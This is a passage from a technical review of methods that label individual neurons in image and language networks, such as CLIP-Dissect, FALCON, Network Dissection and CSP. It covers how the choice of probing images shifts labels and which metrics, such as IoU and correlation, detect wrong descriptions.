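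| Layer | Evaluators, ResNet-18 | Evaluators, ResNet-50 | Workers, ResNet-18 | Workers, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 3.83 | 3.90 |
| layer1 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 3.58 | 3.48 |
| layer2 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 3.56 | 3.41 |
| layer3 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 3.33 | 3.38 |
| layer4 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 3.71 | 3.50 |

The evaluators' average is 0.655, which Oikarinen and Weng summarize as a good match for 65.5% of the neurons. That overstates the result, because a "maybe" could mean that only three of the ten images fit the description, and a layer with only "maybe" answers would score 50%. The workers' average was 3.57, compared with 2.61 for descriptions drawn at random from the word list, so CLIP-Dissect closes only about 40% of the gap between random words and full agreement. Some of the remaining gap must come from neurons that no single word could describe.

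These raters saw only a neuron's top ten images. Oikarinen and Weng also looked at random samples from further down the ranking. The descriptions tended to fit images from the top 0.1% of activations but were often only loosely related to images from the top 1% and 5%. This is unsurprising because SoftWPMI uses only 100 images, or about 0.1% of the probing dataset when it combines ImageNet's validation set with Broden. Descriptions of colors were more consistent than descriptions of objects.

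Oikarinen and Weng also found, for each image, the neuron in the ResNet-50's last hidden layer that contributed most to the network's answer, and guessed the class whose name was closest to that neuron's description. The guess matched the class for 10.3% of images with CLIP-Dissect's descriptions, 3.4% with Network Dissection's and 2.3% with MILAN's. CLIP-Dissect may have had a small advantage, because CLIP's text encoder supplied half of the measure of closeness.

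CLIP-Dissect also compared its descriptions with the network's weights. Hidden neurons with larger weights to a class tended to have descriptions closer to the class name, with a correlation of 0.12 over all two million weights and 0.26 over the 50,000 largest. The method doesn't use the weights to produce descriptions, so this is decent evidence that many of its descriptions in that layer are at least roughly right. But this layer feeds directly into the classes, so the result provides little evidence about earlier layers such as layer3, where the evaluators' scores for the ResNet-18 were lowest.

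CLIP-Dissect's SoftWPMI score can also help identify poor descriptions. Oikarinen and Weng set a cut-off so that neurons scoring above it had an average rating of at least 0.75. Neurons below it averaged 0.53, so a low score is a reason to doubt a description, though low-scoring descriptions are often still usable.

### Naming things that no image shows

In another experiment, Oikarinen and Weng described the output neurons of the ResNet-50 using the training images of CIFAR-100, which contains no dogs or birds. Choosing from ImageNet's 1,000 class names, CLIP-Dissect named the right breed for 46 of the 118 dog-breed neurons (39%) and the right species for 22 of 59 bird neurons (37%). Random guessing would be right about 0.1% of the time. The method named 46% of all output neurons correctly, so the missing animals made surprisingly little difference.

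CLIP-Dissect identified the output neurons for the little blue heron and the great white heron from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. Each of these neurons produces a number for every image, and the highest numbers go to the images that the network rates as most like a heron. If CLIP also rates those images as similar to herons, the bird's name can get the highest score. Subtracting the base rate probably helps, because names that fit the dolphin pictures better are also likely to fit the top images of other neurons.

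Network Dissection can't name a neuron after a concept that is missing from the images, since its IoU for that concept is zero. A captioner like MILAN is also unlikely to succeed, because people don't use the word "heron" to describe a picture of a dolphin. Being able to name such neurons is an advantage for a researcher without suitable images.

The same result is also a reason to distrust the descriptions. Apart from the base rate, SoftWPMI uses only the ranking of the neuron's top 100 images from the network. A hidden neuron that responds to any blue-gray shape against water could have the same top images on CIFAR-100 as the heron neuron, and would then get the same name. "Little blue heron" could be confirmed in this experiment because the neuron was already known to stand for that class. A hidden neuron has no class name to check against, and a reader can't tell from the word alone whether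 the images showed the thing it names. Someone would have to run pictures of herons through the network to find out.

CLIP's associations can also be loose. OpenAI found a finance neuron in CLIP that responds to both piggy banks and the written characters "$$$". Making this neuron fire caused CLIP to classify a dog as a piggy bank. If CLIP-Dissect's top images contain writing, its description may come from the writing instead of the objects.

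Associations may also explain some of the odd words the method returns. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, applied CLIP-Dissect and Network Dissection to the same ResNet-50. They found that CLIP-Dissect tended to give more abstract descriptions, including "fostering" and "bibliographic". Fostering isn't visible in a photograph, but CLIP may associate the word with pictures of puppies, for example. Restricting the concept set to visible things would remove such words, but someone would have to decide what counts as visible.

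Single words can be ambiguous as well. Radford and colleagues note that "boxer" can mean a dog or an athlete, and that ImageNet has separate classes for crane the bird and crane the machine. They also found that CLIP classifies ImageNet images more accurately when the class name is part of a phrase such as "a photo of a crane", because its training texts were rarely single words. CLIP-Dissect's usual concept set contains single words without such a phrase.

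### What averaging loses

Oikarinen and Weng consider the lack of spatial information the main limitation of their method compared with earlier ones. Averaging an activation map can hide a small object. If a lamp neuron reaches 10 in four cells of a 169-cell map and stays at zero elsewhere, its average is 0.24. An image that produces an activation of 0.3 everywhere would rank higher. Using the maximum instead of the average, as Oikarinen and Weng did for some early layers, fixes the ranking, but CLIP still scores the whole picture, including everything around the lamp.

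This causes particular trouble in early layers, where neurons respond to colors and simple patterns. Oikarinen and Weng give several examples from the first layer of a ResNet-152:

- The description of one neuron is "zebra", although the neuron probably just detects stripes.
- Another gets "underwater", where "blue" would be closer. The human annotators made the same mistake.
- A third neuron fires on white backgrounds, which CLIP-Dissect misses entirely.

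The method recognizes many colors, and in a slightly later layer it correctly identified a text detector that MILAN had missed. The first layer got the highest ratings in both studies, but those ratings may be too generous, because a label like "zebra" fits ten pictures of zebras even if the neuron detects stripes.

Using the location of a neuron's activation may also make descriptions more consistent. When Yan and colleagues resampled the probing images 100 times, descriptions from Network Dissection, which uses location, changed less than those from CLIP-Dissect. The difference could also come from the length of the word lists. If CLIP-Dissect chose from 20,000 words and Network Dissection from about 1,200, CLIP-Dissect had many more near-synonyms to switch between.

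### FALCON: cropping and contrast

*Identifying Interpretable Subspaces in Image Representations* (Kalibhat, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2023) also uses CLIP, but only on the part of the image that activates the neuron. Its method, FALCON, starts with the images that push the neuron's activation above a high threshold. It then uses Grad-CAM, a gradient-based technique, to estimate which regions of each image raise the activation, and crops the image to those regions.

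For each crop, FALCON finds the five captions with the highest CLIP similarity in LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned web images. It extracts the nouns, verbs, adjectives and noun phrases, then scores every word w:

score(w) = (1/n) Σ_q max_p C_qp(w).

Here n is the number of crops, and C_qp(w) is the similarity between crop q and its caption p if that caption contains w, and zero otherwise. A word scores well if it appears in closely matching captions for many of the crops. FALCON keeps the words that score above 0.08, so a neuron can have several.

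FALCON then looks for images that resemble the exemplars but don't activate the neuron. In these images, the neuron's activation is below its average, while the layer's other neurons respond much as they do to the exemplars. FALCON captions these images too and removes any word that they share with the exemplars. For one neuron, the words with the highest scores were "white", "dog", "shaggy", "coat", "komondor" (a breed with a corded coat) and "corded". Other white dogs didn't activate the neuron, so FALCON dropped "white" and "dog".

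In principle, this method improves on CLIP-Dissect, which never looks for similar images that leave the neuron inactive. But it can also remove too many words. The contrasting images show that being a white dog isn't enough to activate the neuron. Being white may still be necessary, but the remaining words no longer mention it.

Kalibhat and colleagues asked people which of three descriptions best fit a neuron's exemplars but not the contrasting images. Across 115 neurons, they chose FALCON's description 86.4% of the time, MILAN's 13.5% and Network Dissection's 0.1%. The question closely matches what FALCON is designed to do, and the other two methods did not have the contrasting images. CLIP-Dissect was not included, so the study can't show whether cropping and contrast improve on it.

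FALCON also leaves most neurons without a description. It describes a neuron only if more than ten images exceed the threshold, and Kalibhat and colleagues report that only about 20% of a typical network's final-layer neurons qualify. The share ranges from 0.7% in an ordinary ResNet-50 classifier, or about 14 of its 2,048 neurons, to 26% in a network trained without labels. In its tests, *CoSy* could apply FALCON only to layers 2 to 4 of a ResNet-18. Kalibhat and colleagues cover more neurons by describing groups that fire together, which abandons the assumption that each neuron has its own description.

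### Images that CLIP doesn't know

Both methods depend on CLIP's ability to recognize what is in the images. Radford and colleagues found that CLIP was weak at classifying satellite images, detecting tumors in lymph nodes, recognizing German traffic signs and counting objects. Oikarinen and Weng write that astronomical images are also likely to be a problem. They propose replacing CLIP with a similar model trained for the domain, which requires no other change to the method.

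Salahuddin, Dorszewski and colleagues (2025) did this for mammograms in *Mammo-CLIP Dissect*. They used Mammo-CLIP, a model trained on mammograms and radiology reports, and compiled 763 concepts with two radiologists, about half of them related to mammography. In one network, the five best-matching concepts for neuron 242 all contained the word "calcification", and its top five images all showed calcifications.

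A radiologist confirmed three of these concepts in the images. Of the other two, "secretory calcification" didn't appear in any of the five images, and "stable calcification" can't be verified from a single mammogram because it means calcification that hasn't changed over time. Another neuron was labeled "peri-implant fluid", which isn't visible on mammograms. Salahuddin and colleagues suspect that Mammo-CLIP responds to a keyword such as "implant" and partly ignores the rest of the phrase.

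The evidence for the implant neuron is also weak. Four of its top five images show implants, but so do half of the 84 probing images, and a random ranking would do at least as well about 18% of the time. The program's exemplar set included all 84 images, so only small differences in their degree of membership distinguished the images that activate the neuron from those that don't.

In its main comparison, the study reports that a network trained on mammograms captures more mammography concepts than one trained on ImageNet. However, the researchers used a different model to describe each network. For the ImageNet network, they used an image encoder and a text encoder that had apparently never been trained together, so the resulting matches between images and words may mean little. Using Mammo-CLIP to describe both networks would give a fairer comparison.

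## How the choice of images changes the description

Every method so far describes a neuron from a sample of its behavior. A researcher picks the probing images and decides which activations count as firing before the program searches for a description. Either decision can change the description of the same neuron.

### The same neurons on different images

Oikarinen and Weng repeated their CLIP-Dissect test on output neurons with several sets of probing images but kept the same list of class names. The table shows the share of neurons that CLIP-Dissect named correctly.

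| Similarity function | CIFAR-100 | Broden | ImageNet | ImageNet and Broden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank reorder | 36.3% | 57.5% | 89.8% | 89.9% |
| Weighted PMI | 23.8% | 47.1% | 87.0% | 86.9% |
| SoftWPMI | 46.2% | 70.5% | 95.0% | 95.4% |

The differences depend on whether the images show the things that the neurons detect, not on the number of images. CIFAR-100's training set and ImageNet's validation set both have 50,000 images, and Broden has more. Adding Broden to ImageNet does no harm, probably because images that barely activate a neuron never enter its exemplar set. Soft membership helps most when the images are a poor match for what the neurons detect. It nearly doubles the accuracy of weighted PMI on CIFAR-100 but adds only eight points on ImageNet.

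Hidden neurons have no correct names, but researchers can check whether two sets of images lead to the same label. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran Network Dissection twice on a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, once with 19,733 images from ADE20k and once with 10,103 from Pascal. Both collections are part of Broden, so an ordinary run would have pooled them.

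In the last convolutional layer, 123 neurons passed the IoU cut-off of 0.04 in both runs. About half of them got very different labels (60 according to the main text, 69 according to the appendix).

| Neuron | Label from ADE20k (IoU) | Label from Pascal (IoU) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | plant (0.08) | potted plant (0.19) |
| 435 | runway (0.07) | airplane (0.19) |
| 239 | pool table (0.07) | horse (0.17) |
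| 384 | washer (0.04) | bicycle (0.20) |
| 446 | pool table (0.19) | TV (0.09) |

Ramaswamy and colleagues count the first two rows as agreement. Washing machines and bicycles both have round parts, so neuron 384 may respond to round shapes, which neither collection labels. The comparison leaves out any of the layer's 512 neurons that passed the cut-off in only one run, so it probably understates how much the descriptions depend on the images.

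This is partly because Network Dissection recalculates each neuron's threshold for every image collection. A neuron that responds to pool tables still has a top 0.5% of activations in a collection without pool tables, and the program looks for a label for the image positions where those activations occur.

Polysemantic neurons could also produce such results, since each collection might reveal a different meaning. Ramaswamy and colleagues reject this explanation because only 7 of the 69 neurons had an IoU above 0.04 with both of their labels. That check can miss polysemantic neurons, because a neuron can respond to a rare concept and still have a low IoU with it. Dogs, for example, appear in 12.0% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's. Suppose a dog fills a tenth of each of those images and the neuron's masks cover 0.5% of all pixels. To reach an IoU of 0.04 with "dog", the neuron has to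 fire on about 5% of the dog area in Pascal but about 42% in ADE20k. A neuron that responds to both pool tables and dogs could therefore easily fail the check.

The choice of images also affects methods that look at a whole layer instead of single neurons. Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested TCAV, which finds the direction in a layer's activations that best separates images with a concept from images without it. For 32 concepts common enough in both datasets, the directions learned from ADE20k and Pascal were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.08. Yet both sets of directions separated images well, with average AUCs of 0.92 and 0.88. In a layer with hundreds of neurons, many directions can separate the same images, so both sets can be valid, but it would be a mistake to treat either direction as the network's own representation of the concept.

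Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend choosing probing images that resemble the network's training images. To measure the resemblance, they retrained only the network's last layer on the probing images to reproduce the network's original predictions. The retrained layer matched 75.7% of the predictions with ADE20k and 63.7% with Pascal. The figure was 89.3% for a bird classifier probed with test images from the same source as its training images.

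The advice fits the CLIP-Dissect results, but ordinary images from the same source still may not reveal everything a neuron does. For example, INVERT linked one ImageNet neuron to Chinese text only after Bykov and colleagues had added images of writing.

### One neuron with three apparent meanings

The best-known demonstration of the problem comes from BERT, a language network from 2018. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran sentences from four collections through the network. They took a random selection of neurons in its last layer and read the ten sentences that most activated each one.

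For neuron 221, the top sentences from a collection of Quora questions are questions about what a song means. The top sentences from a set of Wikipedia passages describe historical events and begin with a date. In the top sentences from novels, characters pull out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. Anyone who used only one of these collections would have a clear description and little reason to doubt it.

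To see how common this is, the researchers annotated sets of ten sentences without knowing whether a set contained top sentences or random ones. Two people looked at each set.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% |

On average, a neuron showed 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. Random directions, which mix all the neurons in arbitrary proportions, looked as meaningful as single neurons.

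Bolukbasi and colleagues trace this mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. It gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to come from one neighborhood and share a topic, even if the direction has nothing to do with that topic. The four collections also occupy different regions, which a linear classifier could tell apart with high accuracy, so the sentences furthest along the same direction come from a different neighborhood in each collection. Annotators may also have imagined some of the patterns, since one reported a pattern in 56% of sets while another reported an average of 1.6 patterns per set.

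Some neurons do track the same thing in all four collections, but reading the ten sentences that activate a neuron most is a poor way to find it. The researchers sorted each collection's sentences into five levels of activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent as activation rose. This was true of 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs in a single collection, and of 1.9% in all four. Chance would produce 1.7% in one collection but almost none in all four.

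Merging the collections might not help. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared two collections for the same neuron, the ranges of the top ten activations overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the other cases, every top sentence from one collection activated the neuron more than any from the other, so a merged list would show only the stronger pattern and the neuron would again seem to have one meaning. They therefore recommend testing a description on several datasets separately.

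BERT may be an extreme case. Bau and colleagues found that random mixtures of AlexNet's neurons matched far fewer concepts than the individual neurons did, whereas there was no such difference in BERT. Bolukbasi and colleagues left image networks to future work, but the disagreement between ADE20k and Pascal suggests that those networks have at least a milder form of the problem.

### Which activations count

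MILAN describes a neuron from 15 images and CLIP-Dissect from 100, while Network Dissection uses the top 0.5% of positions. These cut-offs are hard to compare because the first two count images and the third counts positions. For a layer with 7 by 7 maps and a probing dataset of 50,000 images, the top 0.5% is 12,250 positions, which could come from as few as 250 images or as many as 12,250. Network Dissection thus uses many more images than the other two, but only the parts where the neuron is most active.

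Oikarinen and Weng's results from setting each neuron of a ResNet-50 to zero also show how much of a neuron's effect such cut-offs leave out. The table gives the share of the total effect that comes from the images with the highest activations.

| Highest-ranked images | Share of images | Share of effect, conv1 | Share of effect, layer4 | Share of effect, all five layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 (as in MILAN) | 0.03% | 0.05% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
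| 100 (as in CLIP-Dissect) | 0.2% | 0.3% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 2.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| 5,000 | 10% | 12.4% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| 25,000 | 50% | 55.2% | 84.6% | 77.5% |

The top 100 images each matter about eight times as much as an average image, but they are too few to account for much of a neuron's total effect. In conv1, a neuron's effect is spread almost evenly over all images, so the choice of the top ones is nearly arbitrary.

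These figures probably exaggerate the importance of weak activations. Setting a neuron to zero also removes any constant amount it adds on every image, which changes the network's output even though that amount carries no information about the image. Replacing the activation with its average would be a fairer test, but seems unlikely to raise the share of 15 images from 0.3% to anything near a majority.

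A cut-off can hide some of a neuron's responses. Neuron 136 in layer4, for example, responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dogs at lower ones. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images each for "snowmobile" and "ski", so these two classes alone could fill an exemplar set of 100 and leave out all of the roughly 5,900 dog images. The two responses may be related, since ImageNet also has a class for dog sleds, but "skiing" would still be a misleading description of a neuron that often fires for dogs.

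Neuron 140 in the same layer is more consistent. It responds to birds across its activation range, though to different kinds at different levels. A label based on its top images could name the wrong kind of bird, but it would still correctly identify birds as the subject.

One response is to describe several activation ranges separately, as La Rosa and colleagues do. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) points out that raters who see only top images measure recall, so human ratings usually can't reveal the problem.

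### Adding similar images that don't activate the neuron

A neuron's top images often share something besides what activates it. If most cartons in the probing images contain cats, a neuron for cartons may get the label "cat". FALCON deletes words that also fit similar images on which the neuron is inactive, but this can delete too many words.

Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, subtract the shared content from the images' CLIP vectors instead of deleting words. Their method, CSP, takes the 30 images that most activate a neuron. It pairs each one with the most similar image, as measured by CLIP, on which the neuron's activation is below its average. If p is the vector of the top image and n that of its partner, both of length 1, CSP computes

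v = p − γ (p · n) n.

The product p · n measures how much the two images have in common, and γ controls how much of this overlap CSP removes. The program adds up the results for all 30 pairs, giving more weight to images with higher activations, and chooses the label whose CLIP vector has the largest product with the sum.

In a simplified example, "carton" and "cat" are perpendicular vectors of length 1, and a picture of a cat in a carton is 0.6 × carton + 0.8 × cat. Without subtraction, "cat" scores higher, at 0.8 to 0.6. If the partner image shows only a cat, then p · n = 0.8. With γ = 1, CSP removes the "cat" component entirely and leaves 0.6 × carton. With γ = 0.5, it leaves 0.6 × carton + 0.4 × cat, so "carton" still scores higher.

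Bouanani and colleagues tested each label by generating images from it and measuring the neuron's average activation on those images, as a percentage of its highest activation on the probing images. They also computed the correlation between the neuron's activation on real images and a SigLIP model's estimate of how well the label fits them. CSP extends SemanticLens, which averages the vectors of the top images without any contrast.

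| Method | Activation on generated images, ResNet-50 | Activation on generated images, ResNet-101 | Correlation on real images, four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticLens | 28.2% | 35.3% | 0.233 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 31.1% | 36.2% | 0.237 |
| Linear explanations | 31.0% | 34.6% | 0.276 |
| CSP (γ = 1) | 34.4% | 37.1% | 0.242 |

CSP also had the highest activations for features from two sparse autoencoders. Its lead over each of the other methods was statistically significant when all the neurons were pooled, although it was small for ResNet-101. Some of the gain over SemanticLens could come from weighting the images by activation, but the contrast itself also helps, since the ResNet-50 score rose steadily as γ increased from 0 to 1.

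The correlation barely improves, and linear explanations, which are fitted to the whole range of activations, still score clearly higher. Contrasting images therefore seem to give a more precise description of what activates a neuron most strongly, but they give little information about its weaker responses.

Subtraction can also remove too much. For a feature that responds to elephants, the partner images showed other animals from the same habitat. CSP subtracted most of the animal content and returned "elephant tree", a plant. With γ = 0.5, it returned "African elephant".

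The risk is greater when all the images look alike. In a test on photographs of skin lesions, the top images and their partners had an average similarity of 0.96. At that similarity, full subtraction removes 72% of a vector's length, and much of what remains may be noise. With the eight diagnoses as the only candidate labels, CSP's correlation was 0.12, compared with 0.18 for SemanticLens and 0.21 for CLIP-Dissect. The best result, 0.25, came from CSP with γ = 0.5 and additional labels from GPT-5.2, which had seen both groups of images.

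Showing both groups to a model that proposes labels also helps on natural images. With three labels for each of 200 sparse autoencoder features, the number of different labels rose from 390 to 529 out of 600. One feature's top images showed women in various settings and its contrasting images showed mostly men, so the model proposed labels about women instead of the settings.

The number of top images matters less for CSP than for SemanticLens. Increasing it from 30 to 100 lowered the ResNet-50 score by 14% for SemanticLens, 5% for CLIP-Dissect and 4% for CSP. All of these methods still depend on the probing dataset. If every carton in it contains a cat and every cat sits in a carton, the dataset has no contrasting image that shows one without the other.

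### Resampling the images

A researcher with only one probing dataset can at least check how much a description depends on which images the dataset happens to include. Yan and colleagues draw images from the dataset at random, with replacement, to make 100 new sets, each the same size as the original. Each new set contains about 63% of the original images, some more than once. They label the neuron using each set and count how often each label appears.

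| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect, share of runs with the most frequent label | 66.9% | 51.2% | 53.7% |
| Network Dissection, share of runs with the most frequent label | 79.2% | 91.3% | 27.8% |
| CLIP-Dissect, labels needed to cover 90% of runs | 3.1 | 5.9 | 5.6 |
| Network Dissection, labels needed to cover 90% of runs | 2.1 | 1.3 | 7.0 |

For a typical ResNet-50 neuron, CLIP-Dissect gives a label other than its most frequent one in a third of the runs. Network Dissection is more stable on two of the networks but much less stable on ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, so neither method is reliably better. Some of the changes may be harmless, because a switch between near-synonyms counts as a change of label.

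Yan and colleagues propose reporting a set of candidate labels instead of a single one. Their procedure adds labels in order of frequency until the set covers 95 of the 100 runs. They also derive a lower bound on the probability that the set contains the right concept, but the bound assumes that this concept is on the list and scores higher than all the others by a fixed margin. Many hidden neurons probably don't meet that condition. For CLIP-Dissect on ConvNeXt, 100 runs added only about 30% to the computing time, because the networks process each image only once.

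Their theory also indicates how many images a reliable score requires. For an IoU computed on whole images, with |C| concepts to choose from, the measured score is within

√(ln(2|C|/δ) / (2n))

of its true value for all concepts at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. Here n counts only the images in which the neuron fires or the concept is present. With 1,200 concepts, δ = 0.05 and n = 300, the margin is 0.13, more than the entire IoU of most neurons in the earlier sections. A margin of 0.01 would take about 54,000 such images. This is a worst-case bound and actual errors are usually smaller, but it explains why labels for rare concepts are so easily displaced.

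Larger probing datasets seem to produce more accurate labels. When Yan and colleagues increased the probing dataset from 100 to 50,000 images, CLIP-Dissect's label for one neuron varied among "merchandising", "slogan" and "signage", and they judged the labels from larger sets more accurate. The 100-image set is an unfair baseline, though, because CLIP-Dissect uses 100 exemplars, which in that case is every image in the dataset.

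Resampling can't show what would happen with images from another source. The "true value" in the formula is the score on an unlimited supply of images from the same source, so a label can be stable across samples from one dataset and still change with the dataset. For example, dogs are about 24 times as common in Pascal as in ADE20k, and resampling Pascal doesn't remove that difference.

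## How descriptions are scored

A description that stays the same under resampling can still be wrong. To check it, researchers either compare it with a text they trust more or test how well it predicts which images activate the neuron. The same methods can score nearly perfectly on one of these measures and poorly on another.

### Comparing with a reference text

Hernandez and colleagues scored MILAN by how similar its descriptions were to the human descriptions in MILANNOTATIONS. Bai and colleagues found that describing every neuron as "depictions" scores higher on this measure than every real method.

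A simplified calculation shows how using the same word for every neuron can outscore a method that describes some neurons correctly. Text encoders turn each sentence into a vector, which here has length 1. Suppose that half of each human sentence's vector (by squared length) is a component shared by all descriptions of pictures, and the other half is specific to the neuron. Two sentences about different neurons then have a similarity of 0.5. A word that consists only of the shared component has a similarity of √0.5, or about 0.71, with every sentence. A method that gets the specific half exactly right for a share p of the neurons and completely wrong for the rest averages 0.5 + 0.5p, so it has to be right about more than 41% of the neurons to score higher than that word.

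The annotations could still be useful for testing whether a description is closer to the human text for its own neuron than to the text for other neurons. Describing every neuron with the same word would do no better than chance on this test.

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) raise the more basic objection that comparing texts assumes each neuron has one correct description and that someone has found it. Neither assumption is likely to hold for a neuron that fires for several unrelated things or for a graphical pattern that has no name.

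A classifier's output neurons do have a correct description, the class name. But unless a method returns exactly that name, the score again depends on the measure of text similarity. On the output neurons of a ResNet-50, Bai and colleagues' Describe-and-Dissect beat MILAN by 0.18 with one sentence encoder, by 0.05 with CLIP's text encoder and by 0.008 with BERTScore. The three measures have different scales, so these numbers aren't directly comparable, but a reader who saw only one could easily misjudge the lead.

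### Showing people the top images

Researchers most often test a hidden neuron's description by asking raters whether it fits the images that activate the neuron most. This test, used by Bau and colleagues, Oikarinen and Weng, and Bai and colleagues, doesn't require reference texts.

Oikarinen and colleagues show that when raters see only the images that most activate a neuron, the study measures only recall, the share of images activating the neuron that show the concept. It doesn't measure precision, the share of the concept's images that activate the neuron. If a neuron's top ten images all show dalmatians, the descriptions "dalmatian", "dog", "animal" and "thing" all have perfect recall. Raters would have to see images of other dogs to find out that most dogs don't activate the neuron.

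Precision and recall swap depending on what is treated as the prediction. Here, the description predicts when the neuron fires. Zhou and colleagues instead treated the neuron as a detector that predicts when the concept is present, so they used "precision" for the number called recall here.

Raters may partly correct for the problem. Someone asked to rate from 1 to 5 how well "thing" describes ten dalmatians will probably give it a low score for being vague. But raters can't tell whether a word is as specific as the neuron, because they can only judge it against the pictures.

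Researchers keep using this test largely because it measures recall, which requires labels only for the images that activate the neuron. Every other score also requires knowing where else the concept appears.

### Two vectors and a metric

Oikarinen and colleagues found that almost all the published ways of scoring a description have the same structure. The activation vector a has one entry per image, the neuron's activation. The concept vector c also has one entry per image, the probability that the concept is present. A metric then compares the two vectors. For metrics that need yes-or-no values, a researcher sets the highest activations to 1 and the others to 0, and rounds the concept probabilities. With sums over all images,

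recall = Σ ac / Σ a

precision = Σ ac / Σ c

IoU = Σ ac / (Σ a + Σ c − Σ ac).

The Pearson correlation can use the original values:

correlation = (1/n) Σ (a − mean of a)(c − mean of c) / (σ_a σ_c),

where n is the number of images and σ is the standard deviation of each vector. A correlation of 1 means that the description predicts the activations perfectly, up to scale, and 0 means that it doesn't help.

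Suppose a neuron fires on 50 of 10,000 images, all of them dogs, and the dataset has 500 dog images. For the description "dog", recall is 50/50 = 1, precision is 50/500 = 0.1 and IoU is 50/500 = 0.1. If the neuron is either on or off, its covariance with "dog" is 0.005 − 0.005 × 0.05 = 0.00475. The standard deviations are √(0.005 × 0.995) = 0.0705 for the neuron and √(0.05 × 0.95) = 0.218 for "dog", so the correlation is about 0.31.

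If the 50 images are all the dalmatians in the dataset, other descriptions compare as follows:

| Description | Images that fit it | Recall | Precision | IoU | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| animal | 4,000 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| dog | 500 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| dalmatian | 50 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| dalmatian on a sofa | 10 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.45 |

The correct description, "dalmatian", ties with the two that are too general on recall and with the one that is too specific on precision. It ranks first on both IoU and correlation.

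Existing studies differ in where the concept vector comes from as well as in the metric:

| Evaluation | Source of the concept vector | Metric |
|---|---|---|
| Reading by hand (Zhou and colleagues) | Crowd workers | Recall |
| Network Dissection | Pixel labels | IoU |
| INVERT | Image labels | AUC |
| CoSy | Generated images | AUC and difference in mean activation |
| GPT-4 descriptions of text neurons (Bills and colleagues) | A language model's predictions | Correlation on a selected sample |
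| Linear explanations | SigLIP's predictions | Correlation |

Oikarinen and colleagues add that the images used to score a description should differ from those used to find it. Network Dissection uses the same images for both, so the highest of its 1,197 IoU scores is probably somewhat too high, since chance partly determines which description scores highest.

### Testing the metrics

Oikarinen and colleagues tested which metrics can detect a wrong description by corrupting a neuron's correct concept vector in two ways.

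- In the missing-labels test, they removed each positive label with a probability of one half. The result stands for a description that is too specific.
- In the extra-labels test, they added positive labels to random images until there were about twice as many. The result stands for a description that is too general.

A useful metric should give a lower score after either change. The researchers scaled each metric to run from 0 to 1, and a metric passed if its score fell by more than 0.001 for over 90% of neurons. They tested the metrics on simulated neurons that matched a concept perfectly and on real neurons from eight combinations of network and dataset, including language models.

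Most mistakes in descriptions resemble one of these two changes. "Dog faces" is too specific for the neuron that fires for dog faces and cupcakes, because it leaves out the cupcakes. "Water" is too general for the neuron that fires for water that isn't blue. Adding random labels is cruder than using a real broader category, but the researchers got essentially the same results when they used broader categories, such as "dog" in place of one breed.

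The table shows how often each metric noticed the damage on real neurons.

| Metric | Missing labels | Extra labels | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | No |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | No |
| AUC, predicting the firings | 95.0% | 59.2% | No |
| AUC, predicting the concept | 52.8% | 100.0% | No |
| Difference in mean activation | 59.8% | 99.3% | No |
| Correlation, top-and-random sample | 87.8% | 60.3% | No |
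| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Yes |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | Yes |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | Yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | Yes |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | Yes |

F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, and AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the cut-off changes. None of the other seven metrics clearly passed. Plain accuracy and Spearman correlation, which compares ranks, failed both tests. Weighted PMI, which MILAN and CLIP-Dissect use to choose descriptions, passed only with some settings.

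Several of the five successful metrics are closely related. F1 equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so the two always rank descriptions in the same order. Correlation is cosine similarity computed after subtracting each vector's mean. Without that subtraction, cosine similarity depends heavily on a neuron's average activation, which is a reason to prefer correlation. IoU, which Network Dissection introduced to this field in 2017, passes both tests, while several metrics that researchers adopted later fail one.

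The failures mostly come from rare concepts. An AUC can measure how well the concept predicts the neuron's firings or how well the neuron predicts the concept. When the firings are predicted, "dog" gets 0.98 for the dalmatian neuron, because the 450 other dogs are a small part of the 9,950 images that don't activate it. When the concept is predicted, as in INVERT, "dalmatian on a sofa" gets 0.998. In both cases, thousands of images with no dogs and no firings raise the score. For an ideal neuron that fires on one image in a thousand, doubling the number of images labelled with the concept lowers the first kind of AUC by only 0.0005. The cut-off of 0.001 is arbitrary, but a difference this small would be hard to detect with real data.

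Correlation fails when researchers compute it on a top-and-random sample, where half the images have very high activations. Bills and colleagues scored their descriptions of text neurons on such samples. If the sample for a dalmatian neuron contains 25 dalmatians and 25 random images, one of which shows another kind of dog, the description "dog" is wrong about only one image in 50. Its correlation is then 0.96, compared with 0.31 without oversampling. Oversampling the top images brings the score closer to recall, and researchers can correct for this by giving those images less weight.

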